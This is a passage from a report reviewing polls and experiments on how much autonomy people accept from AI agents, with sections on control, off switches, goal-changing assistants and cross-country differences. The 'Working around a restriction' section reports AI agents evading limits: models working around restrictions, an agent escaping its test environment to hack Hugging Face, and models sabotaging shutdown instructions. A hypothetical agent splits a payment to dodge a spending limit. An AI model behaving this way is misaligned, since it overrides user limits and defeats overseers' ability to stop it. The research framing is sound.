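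A veto also protects users less if they can't tell a good plan from a bad one. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people delegated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, to an agent that drew up a plan and then carried it out. Users could inspect the plan and intervene. The arrangement worked when the plan was good and users stayed involved, but trust fell easily when a plan merely looked plausible. A traveller who approves a sensible-looking itinerary and later finds a forty-minute connection in it may decide that approving the plan gave her little protection.

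### Trading control against results

The communication researcher Gabi Schaap and colleagues at Radboud University took a more direct approach in three experiments with 1,192 people, on decisions about money and dating. Within each experiment, they varied whether a human or an algorithm would decide, how large the benefits would be and whether the participant kept control. They described the human and the algorithm in the same way.

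In AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), Schaap explains that people preferred whichever decision-maker, human or algorithm, offered them "the greatest yields or the most control". Schaap predicts that preferences will shift towards algorithms as they keep improving.

Participants therefore had both motives, but neither was specific to machines. This conflicts somewhat with Li and colleagues' finding that acting counts against an AI more than against a human. Schaap's experiments assigned the amount of control at random, so other differences between studies cannot explain the result. But they described humans and algorithms identically, whereas people outside the laboratory usually have different information and existing beliefs about each. Some of the penalty on AI that acts may come from those beliefs.

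The forecast also depends on how people weigh control against benefits. In three later experiments with 841 participants, Schaap had people compare human and algorithmic decision-makers that offered different amounts of control and different benefits. There was again little sign that people disliked algorithms by default, and both control and benefits affected their choices. But the weight they gave to each depended on whether the decision concerned money or romance, so someone who lets an agent move her savings may not want it to answer messages from a date.

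*Measuring preferences for algorithms* reports an experiment that used a menu of choices to measure how willing people were to cede control to an algorithm. When participants learned how accurate the algorithm was, they became more willing to rely on it, even where ceding control cost them more than trusting their own assessment. They still used it less than its accuracy warranted. Some may have doubted the accuracy figures, and others may have been willing to pay to make the decision themselves.

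Agents that act on real accounts let researchers ask users whether autonomy or poor performance bothers them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines this question with 20 students who knew chatbots well but had little experience of delegating to an agent. It separates dissatisfaction with errors in an agent's output from dissatisfaction with an agent that goes beyond what the user thought she had authorised. The sample is too small to estimate how common each complaint is, but the distinction suits current products. For example, the problem with Matt Robb's Muse sale was a pickup he didn't know about.

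Different people may also have different objections. According to *In Praise of Computation*, participants split about evenly when simply choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Learning about the algorithm moved a significant number of them towards it but left a significant number unmoved. Better agents, and better evidence that they work, should win over people like the first group. Designers would probably have to offer people like the second group something other than accuracy, such as a veto they can actually use.

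## AI that sets its own goals

Few surveys ask directly whether people would let an AI choose its own goals. Most ask about keeping AI under human control, being able to shut it down, or holding back AI that is smarter than people. These are different questions, because an AI that chooses its own projects could still have a working off switch, and one far more intelligent than any person could still work only on tasks that people give it.

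Even a direct question would need careful wording, because a new goal can be minor or serious. An agent sets a new goal when it notices a price cut and prepares a refund request, but also when it decides a meeting in Lisbon isn't worth the fare and cancels the trip. Many people would presumably welcome the refund and be furious about the cancelled trip. Others might find the question puzzling, since *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 41.5% of survey respondents agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do.

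The nearest thing to a direct question comes from a poll of readers of the Epoch Times, a US newspaper. According to California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*, 76% expected AI to develop objectives that humans had not specified. A reader poll can't represent the public, and this one measured what readers expected AI to do rather than what they would allow.

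### Control, shutdown and intelligence

Five polls of Americans provide most of the indirect evidence. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, while Congress and the White House were considering how to regulate advanced AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that September by the Associated Press-NORC polling centre (AP-NORC). CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University released a poll on 30 September. The Future of Life Institute had surveyed 2,000 adults a year earlier for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

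| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result | What the result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% agree, 6% disagree | Wanting to be able to stop an AI, whatever its goals |
| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree | Wanting proof of control before AI becomes that capable |
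| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control as a government priority | About 80% call it extremely or very important | Wanting people to have authority over AI in general |
| Future of Life Institute | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% say only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never | Wanting a limit on how capable AI becomes |
| Quinnipiac | Whether harm by people using AI or by autonomous AI agents is more worrying | 52% say people, 33% say agents | Which danger people fear more |
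| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried | Fear of what AI might do unprompted |

People can want an off switch for AI without having any view about AI setting its own goals. The switch would let them stop an AI that had begun to pursue a goal of its own, but also one that terrorists were using to design a weapon or that a fault had caused to delete hospital records.

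The question also did not specify what an off switch would be. The institute's report describes several possibilities, including restricting access to the specialised chips that AI needs, revoking users' access to a model and cutting the power to a data centre. It also cites laboratory tests in which AI models sabotaged instructions to shut down, although voters who agreed with the statement presumably assumed that the switch would work.

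The agree/disagree format probably raised the institute's figures, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. The statements also didn't mention any drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, includes one more statement about control, and 84% agreed with it. It claimed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and demanded that Congress address it. People who accepted only one part could not answer accurately.

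The institute has an interest in AI policy. It conducts polls to inform policymakers, and it wrote and ran this questionnaire itself, using opt-in panels. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its earlier questions, and the results matched closely. This gives some reassurance about the panels, but it doesn't test the wording because YouGov kept it the same.

The institute's forced choices are more informative because they made respondents weigh one policy against another. It offered three approaches, two at a time:

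- no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity;
- mandatory standards, with safeguards against extreme risks such as AI evading human control;
- a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe.

Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. But they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, so support for the ban was three times as high against no regulation as against standards. The institute concludes that many people who chose the ban seem to have been rejecting unregulated AI more than calling for a prohibition.

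These choices also help to interpret the 82% who would hold back smarter-than-human AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% (82 + 66 − 100) wanted to hold it back and also preferred standards to a ban. Those answers are compatible because the ban covered anything more powerful than today's AI, even if it was less intelligent than a person, and the standards were supposed to stop AI from escaping human control. Respondents could favor both control and progress, but nobody asked them whether an AI that met the standards could then choose its own goals.

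AP-NORC's result is more representative because the poll used a randomly recruited panel. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of respondents rated technological innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that highly. So the eight in ten who prioritized human control were not simply calling everything important. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritized human control.

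"Human control" is still a broad phrase, and one respondent may have been thinking about approving a purchase while another was thinking about a parole hearing or AI taking over. The poll supports the claim that Americans want people to have authority over AI, but it doesn't show how much initiative they would let an AI take under that authority.

### Superhuman and sentient AI

The Future of Life Institute asked people how capable AI should become. It works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, so it has an interest in the answers. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) explains that the research company Bryson Gillette conducted the interviews online, reaching people by text message and through a panel. Respondents read short definitions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" before they answered.

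For expert-level AI, 40% wanted development to stop until it was proven safe and controllable, and 17% wanted it never to be developed. The 64% who opposed building superhuman AI, at least for now, also include both kinds of opponent. The two groups would disagree if someone built an AI and proved it safe and controllable, because that would satisfy only the people who had wanted proof. Those people might still object to an AI that chose its own goals, or they might accept it as long as people could overrule it.

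Respondents' highest-rated reasons for not developing advanced AI included human extinction, people becoming enfeebled and power becoming concentrated. An AI with its own goals could cause extinction, but so could a person using an obedient AI. The other two fears hardly depend on who sets the AI's goals. People could become helpless by relying on machines that do exactly what they are told, and a company could use such machines to dominate everyone else.

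Researchers at the Sentience Institute, which studies how people think about AI minds, had found broad support for bans before most consumer agents existed. For their Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, they questioned 3,500 American adults in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported that 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. An AI could be sentient or smarter than humans without choosing its own goals, so the AIMS results, like the later polls, are only indirect evidence of what people think about AI that does choose them.

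The survey had at least one later wave, in 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared that wave's nationally representative sample with a second one from the online panel Prolific. Respondents in the two samples were similar in age and sex but gave substantially different answers to some questions.

### Fear of AI that acts on its own

The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls asked more about the dangers of AI than about what people would allow it to do. In the CBS poll, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Someone worried about AI acting alone may be imagining a machine that sets its own goal of attacking people, or an agent that sets no goal of its own but does terrible damage while carrying out an ordinary instruction.

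In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people misusing AI agents, while 33% were more worried about the agents themselves. The poll also found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac published the results after a series of warnings about "rogue AI agents", which may have made that danger easier to imagine.

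People who worry about misuse of AI and people who worry about AI choosing its own goals can support the same policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. A test that stops a model from helping someone build a bioweapon would reassure the first group, while the second would want tests of whether a model tries to evade its operators. Broad support for standards therefore doesn't show how much of the public is worried about AI choosing its own goals.

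Opinion on the pace of development is also more moderate than some poll headlines suggest. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. A year earlier, 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey had supported an "immediate pause" until advanced AI was proven safe. Some people may have changed their minds over the year, but Quinnipiac's slowdown option probably also attracted many who would otherwise have backed a pause.

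### An assistant that changes its goal

Experiments come closer than polls to showing how people react to an AI that chooses its own goals. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) described the same imaginary assistant in different ways to see whether autonomy or sentience affected people's reactions more.

In one pilot study, 100 Americans ranked the capacities they associated with the word "autonomy". The core capacities included free will, independence from others and changing one's goals. Some of the people who told Quinnipiac that they feared "autonomous AI agents" may therefore have been thinking of AI with its own goals, even though the question didn't mention goals.

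The assistant in the experiments, Corion, did calculations, solved problems, and found and summarised information. In the first experiment, 254 US adults read one of two descriptions of it. In one, Corion could never turn itself on and did not act independently. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, it stayed off until someone needed a new calculation. In the other, Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. When the breeze came, it switched itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead.

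All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime when its colleagues stopped. They rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, including how they thought people should treat it, whether it might harm them and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

The second experiment, with 256 people, used the same procedure but varied sentience. One Corion felt nothing when the breeze came, while the other felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time. The table shows the difference each attribute made, as Cohen's d. Here d compares two descriptions of an AI rather than an AI and a human, so a positive number means adding the attribute strengthened the reaction.

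| Reaction | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| People should treat AI with respect and care | 0.44 | 0.24 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Considerations of fairness apply to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Some advanced AI should be banned | 0.12 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.30 |

People tend to assume that autonomy and sentience go together. Participants who read only that Corion had feelings also rated it as more autonomous, and those who read only that it was autonomous rated it as more able to feel. Two further experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, therefore specified whether Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

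This time, only autonomy made AI seem more harmful. Sentience had a larger effect on how much of a mind people saw in Corion, and both attributes made people more concerned about how AI is treated. Across all the reactions in the four experiments, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Sentience had the larger average mostly because it changed what people thought Corion was like, while autonomy more reliably made AI seem threatening.

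Even so, an assistant that abandoned its assigned work to read about the weather apparently made people only a little more worried about AI, and the effect was smaller in the later experiments. Converting the published statistics to Cohen's d gives an effect of about 0.28 in the first experiment, 0.24 in the third, and 0.11 in the fourth. People might have reacted more strongly if the assistant's new goal had cost someone money, or if they had been relying on the calculations.

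Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it. The largest experiment was precise enough to make an effect much above 0.1 unlikely. Sentience increased support for bans in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

People may still object to AI choosing its own goals. The questions about bans concerned technologies such as sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans, so someone alarmed by Corion's change of plan had no obvious way to say so. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that what people learn about one AI may have little effect on the policies they support. They also cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

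Unlike the other version, the autonomous Corion could turn itself on, act independently and change its goal, and any of these might have made it seem threatening. An assistant that turned itself on to finish a calculation its boss had requested would be a useful comparison, because it would act without approval but keep its assigned goal.

All the participants came from Prolific, and the 2024 AIMS comparison gives reason to doubt that their average ratings match the country's. The differences between versions are more trustworthy than the averages.

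### Working around a restriction

An agent can also go further than its user wanted without choosing a new goal. Suppose the traveller tells her agent to rebook the Lisbon flight and sets a limit of $300 per payment. The cheapest seat costs $340, so the agent arranges to pay in two instalments of $170. It is still pursuing the goal she gave it, but it has got around her limit.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent powered by OpenAI models that pursued a high score on a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

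This behaviour falls between acting without approval and setting one's own goals. The person chose the goal, but the agent chose means that someone had tried to rule out. No poll appears to have asked people what an agent should do when a restriction keeps it from finishing an assigned task, but the answers on control and off switches suggest that most people would want it to stop.

The best available evidence comes from focus groups in July and August 2026, in which the research consultancy Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women. Participants rated what they heard as they listened. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

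For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Participants brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people.

These sessions can't show how widespread that reaction would be. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it changed other parts of the script between July and August, including an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The script also presented the incident as an AI escaping, hacking and deceiving. Emphasising that the agent was trying to do well on a test might have prompted fewer comparisons with *Terminator*, or it might have been just as alarming.

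The July sessions help explain why off switches are popular. Participants supported six policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks from future AI.

Agents that work around restrictions are a particular problem for the bounded-delegation view. Someone who lets an agent handle her travel because it must ask before paying is relying on it to follow that rule. If it would split a payment to avoid a spending limit, she has little reason to expect it to ask for approval when asking gets in its way. People who would happily delegate within limits might then prefer to delegate much less.

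People's answers would probably depend on whose restriction the agent evaded. A traveller who objects to an agent evading her spending limit might be pleased if it evaded an airline's rule against automated bookings to get her a seat. The airline would object, as might a passenger who had followed the rule and missed the last seat. A survey that asked only users about their own agents would miss these objections.

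## How far countries and cultures differ

Most of the polls described so far were of Americans or Britons, but companies sell the same agents in many countries. OpenAI, for example, has to decide whether the approval settings that suit a Dot's user in Boston also suit one in Bangalore. The evidence from other countries is thinner, but it suggests that people in many places want an agent to ask before it does anything important. They seem to differ more over how much autonomous AI appeals to them in principle and who should write its rules.

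### Rules for AI in seven countries

The largest recent comparison is about regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. Three features of the proposals varied at random:

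- the objective, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation;
- the rule-maker, which was either government authorities or technology firms;
- the level, which was either national or international.

Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective and people had to choose on other grounds. In the remaining 57%, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 / 0.57), or roughly 60% to 40%. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much as the objective.

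The preference for safety was similar in all three areas. People also favoured government over firms in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two in the workplace. Preferences differed more between countries than between areas, as the table shows.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
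| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| US | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaning towards safety, but not significantly | Government | National |

The Chinese result has a p-value of 0.072, which means that if Chinese people had no preference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers usually require fewer than 5. The Indian result is also uncertain. The article counts India among the countries that prefer safety, but its supplement lists both India and China as narrowly missing significance when the researchers weight the sample to match the population. Without weights, both results are significant. People in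 both countries most likely lean towards safety, but less than Europeans and Americans do. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that hopes for economic growth from technology may explain the difference.

These findings concern preferences about regulation, not tolerance of autonomy, since none of the proposals specified whether an AI could act without approval. Someone who put safety first might have been thinking of job losses or biased policing, and might still be happy to let an agent buy her groceries. The experiment does suggest that countries would agree more easily on what AI rules should aim for than on who should write them. Rules that put safety first and come from governments working together were fairly popular in China, Europe and the US, but Chinese respondents most favored rules from their own government.

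### Asking before acting

Surveys about agents themselves show more agreement. In Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, 77% preferred a human to approve before an agent acts, close to the share YouGov found in Britain. Only one in ten were fully comfortable with an agent acting independently, including on financial decisions. Almost half (47%) wanted to approve every financial transaction manually, and 44% would limit an agent to certain actions in apps they had chosen.

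Blackbox also asked what people would do if an agent made an expensive mistake, such as a non-refundable hotel booking for the wrong date. Only 14% would stop using the agent, while 55% would keep it for tasks that did not involve money. The other 31% would go on using it for everything and treat the mistake as their own. If people behaved as they predicted, most would respond to such a mistake by narrowing the agent's permissions.

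The survey's sponsor, Sumsub, is an identity-verification company, so it has an interest in findings such as the 78% who said that a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust. Blackbox doesn't report results separately for the three places, and opinion could differ considerably between them. It also classed only 24 of the 1,050 respondents as sceptics, which may mean that the sample was unusually open to agents. If so, even more people in the wider population might want to approve an agent's actions.

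The broadest evidence comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys of about 1,000 people each, across dozens of countries. The sixth round, held in August 2025 according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, was about agents. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants preferred an AI that asks permission in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if that made it slower. This question is better than most because it mentions a drawback of asking permission. However, the project doesn't split the answers by region, so most people in some countries could still prefer speed.

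In the ninth round of its survey, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about decisions that affect a whole community. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make such decisions for them, and only 8.4% wanted another human to. Nearly half wanted to decide for themselves after an AI had helped them understand the issues. Many also ruled out AI for the gravest decisions even if it were more accurate than people. For example, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group measured, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

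People still seem to want control over AI agents after discussing them. In October 2024, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents in small groups and question experts. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries became more positive about AI, and that support fell for the idea that proactive agents are intrusive. But participants were still less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own when the user didn't know about it.

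The nine-country survey of military AI by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that people in different countries may also differ less in how they rank uses of AI than in their overall enthusiasm for it.

### Control and connection

Cultural psychologists offer a reason to expect larger differences. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from two ways of thinking about the self. In the independent model, people see themselves as separate from their surroundings and act on them to get what they want, while in the interdependent model they see themselves as part of their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research associates the independent model with European Americans and the interdependent model with Chinese people, and finds both among African Americans.

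The researchers first tested whether this contrast held for people's ideals. They gave 373 people seven pictures with arrows of different sizes between a person and the environment, and asked which showed the ideal relationship. On a scale where 7 meant the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

The main study asked 348 people to imagine a future AI for one of six purposes, such as running a home, improving teamwork or protecting wildlife. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel a connection with it. They then chose between paired descriptions of their ideal AI, such as "AI has little autonomy" and "AI has autonomy". The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

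| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Ideal AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Ideal AI has spontaneity when performing tasks | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| Ideal AI interacts on terms made by AI, not by people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese participants still cared about control, averaging well above the scale's midpoint of 3. They differed moderately from European Americans on control (d ≈ 0.5) and more than twice as much on connection (d ≈ 1.2). Chinese participants also preferred a more active AI than European Americans did, as measured by all nine pairs of descriptions. Ge and colleagues estimate that a weaker wish for control accounts for about an eighth of this difference and a stronger wish for connection for about three-tenths, with the rest unexplained.

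About three-quarters of Ge's Chinese participants wanted an ideal AI to have autonomy, and about three-quarters of Blackbox's respondents in the region wanted an agent to ask before acting. These results are compatible, because someone may like the idea of an AI companion that takes the initiative and still refuse to let today's software spend her savings. Participants also had to interpret "autonomy" for themselves, and the Chinese translation may suggest something different from the English word, which Americans in the study by Pauketat and colleagues associated with free will. Ge's question is probably a better measure of what sort of AI people find appealing, while Blackbox's is probably a better measure of what they would permit.

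According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants in the five-country discussions favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and also consistently favoured options that gave users control.

The study was small, and its groups differed in more than culture. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% were men, compared with 46%. The differences in preferences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, but they acknowledge that other differences between the samples could still be responsible. They also don't know whether these preferences predict how people would actually interact with AI.

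### Answer styles and missing people

Ratings are harder to compare across countries because people in some places use the upper end of a scale more freely, whatever the question. Suppose respondents in one country rate an agent that asks permission at 6 out of 7 and one that doesn't at 5, while respondents in another country give them 4 and 3. The first public looks far more tolerant of the agent that doesn't ask, but both prefer the agent that asks by one point.

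In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did. The researchers attribute this mainly to how people use rating scales, so they rely on choices between proposals instead. The survey also asked whether AI requires regulation. China had the highest average agreement (5.59 out of 7), but some of that may also reflect a habit of giving high ratings. Such a habit can't fully explain Ge's results, because her Chinese participants gave lower ratings than the Americans for control and higher ones for connection.

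Careless answers are another problem. Lundgren and Tallberg included an attention check that told people to ignore the apparent question and tick two particular boxes. In India, 52.6% failed it, compared with 28.5% in South Africa. People who choose proposals without reading them push the result towards an even split, so part of India's apparent indifference could be inattention. However, removing everyone who failed made little difference to the overall findings.

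Online samples in poorer countries also miss many people. Only 5.2% of the Indian respondents were in the lowest education group, so the polling company gave some of them a great deal of weight, with one person's answers counting as much as those of 17 average respondents. Heavy weighting makes an estimate less precise. When the average weight is 1, the effective sample size is approximately:

respondents / (1 + standard deviation of the weights²)

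India's effective sample size is 2,060 / (1 + 2.39²), or about 307 people. China's is about 1,925, because its weights hardly varied. Both countries showed a weak preference for safety, but the estimate is rough for India and fairly precise for China.

The Global Dialogues have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, calculates that weighting the 1,037 people in the sixth round to match the world's population by country, sex and age would give an effective sample of only 202. The margin of error on "eight in ten" would then rise from about two and a half percentage points to about five and a half, and comparisons between regions would be much less certain. The shortage of rural people is more serious still, since weighting an average round by country and by urban or rural residence would reduce its effective sample to about 96.

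Weighting cannot make a survey represent people it never reached. Two-thirds of the ninth round's participants were under 35, and all needed reliable internet access. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that the round is not a nationally representative poll. EY cautions that its results for India, China, Brazil and Japan describe only people who are online. Telephone interviews can reach some people who are offline. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) relied mainly on such interviews, with about 1,000 respondents in each country.

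People outside these samples may have quite different views on approving an AI's actions. For instance, a farmer who shares a phone with her family might worry about who gives the approval, a concern that is unlikely to come up in surveys of young city-dwellers.

### Culture, trust and experience

Suppose a woman moves from Shanghai to Munich and takes her AI agent with her. If her willingness to let it act comes from ideas about people and their surroundings that she grew up with, that willingness should change little at first. If it depends on whether she expects someone to correct a mistake, it should change as she learns how far she can rely on German banks and courts. If it comes from practice, it should depend on how much she uses AI in each city. There is some evidence for each explanation, but no study described here measured all three together.

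Ge and colleagues provide the best evidence that culture shapes these preferences. European and African Americans also differed in how active they wanted AI to be, which strengthens the case because they live in the same country and use much the same products. However, one set of participants chose among the pictures and another described their ideal AI. The study therefore shows that groups with a more interdependent ideal also wanted more active AI, but not whether the same individuals held both views.

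The Collective Intelligence Project emphasises trust in institutions as the explanation. Its participants in Asia tended to trust AI companies more and governments less, while those in Europe did the reverse. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* states that the level of oversight people ask for often correlates with this difference, but gives no figures. The contrast in trust may itself be modest, since the article describes 31.9% trust in AI companies in Asia as high, while the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* puts the worldwide figure for the year at about 34%.

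Blackbox's survey suggests that trust could affect whether people want to approve an agent's actions. Only 39% of respondents trusted existing rules to protect them if an agent made a mistake. They also disagreed about who should be responsible for a financial mistake: 38% said everyone involved, 28% the company that built the AI, 20% the user and 14% the platform where the transaction took place. Blackbox describes the approval step as a kind of insurance. If that is right, a guaranteed refund might make people in any country more willing to let an agent act alone.

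Low trust can also have the opposite effect, making people more open to AI, when the decision is a public one. In the sixth Global Dialogue, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Someone who distrusts officials might welcome AI in a government office but still want to approve each payment her own agent makes, because she doubts they would help her recover the money if a payment went wrong. A single national score for trust would not predict both attitudes.

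The evidence that experience with AI makes people more enthusiastic about it comes mainly from EY, which sorts its 23 markets into three groups. In the most enthusiastic group, 24% of people had recently used AI that acts for them, compared with 13% and 11% in the others, and 36% had received significant training in AI, compared with 19% and 15%. But EY formed the groups partly by people's use of autonomous AI and their positive feelings about AI. Some of the gap in use therefore comes from how the groups were defined, and it is hard to tell whether experience produced the enthusiasm. The groups differed little in the share of people who expected AI to leave them with fewer decisions to make (23% to 28%).

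In Ge's study, Chinese participants reported the least familiarity with AI of the three groups but were the most likely to want it to have autonomy. With culture and the other factors held constant, people more familiar with AI thought control was slightly more important and were not clearly more in favor of an active AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI were also more likely to think it needed regulation. Experience may lead people to use agents more without reducing their desire to control them.

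### Settings for a country or for a person

If limits on AI autonomy should vary, a company could set them by country or let each user choose. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India a similar question, in a forum that several technology companies supported. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants in both countries preferred agents tailored to their culture over standardised ones, but wanted the agent to ask about their preferences rather than infer them from their location or language.

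The two publics also appear to have reached similar conclusions about autonomy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to these uses with safeguards such as user approval before the agent completed an action. Neither account gives separate figures for the two countries. Meta also has an interest in the result, because it now sells an agent that works this way.

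The preference for being asked makes sense given how much people within a country disagree. If a company gave everyone in China an agent with wide permissions because Chinese people tend to like autonomous AI, it would misjudge the quarter of Ge's Chinese participants who wanted AI to have little autonomy. It would probably also misjudge many who liked autonomous AI but would still want to see the fare before the agent paid.

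## Whether tolerance is rising or falling

A company that lets users choose an agent's permissions still has to pick the default settings, and defaults that suit people now may seem too cautious or too lax in a few years. People might use AI more, worry about it more, trust it more, or become more willing to let it act alone, and any of these changes could happen without the others. For example, a traveller could have her agent search for flights every week and grow more worried about AI's effect on jobs, while still insisting on approving every ticket.

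Pollsters can measure such changes only by repeating a question. In the United States, the Rutgers researchers have collected three waves of answers since late 2024, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares results from 2023 onwards. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, has tracked worry about AI for longer, as McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers Pew's questions about use, and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center) covers one about control.

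| Subject | Share of US adults who... | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | have used a major AI tool (Rutgers) | 50% in late 2024 | 72% in 2026 |
| Use | use ChatGPT (Pew) | 18% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |
| Worry | are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 52% in 2026 |
| Worry | think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
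| Anger | are angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in 2026 |
| Trust | are confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers) | about 46% in late 2024 | 46% in 2026 |
| Trust | trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Control | want more control over how AI is used in their lives (Pew) | 55% in 2024 | 61% in 2025 |

Pew reworded its ChatGPT question in 2026, but the figure had already reached 34% the year before.

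### More use without more trust

Americans use AI far more than they did two years ago. In the Rutgers surveys, personal use rose from 45% to 68%, and use for work rose from 32% to 44% of employed adults. Using AI seems to make people feel they understand it. Among daily users, 82% said they knew the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%. Regular use might therefore make people more comfortable with an agent without making them better at knowing when to check it.

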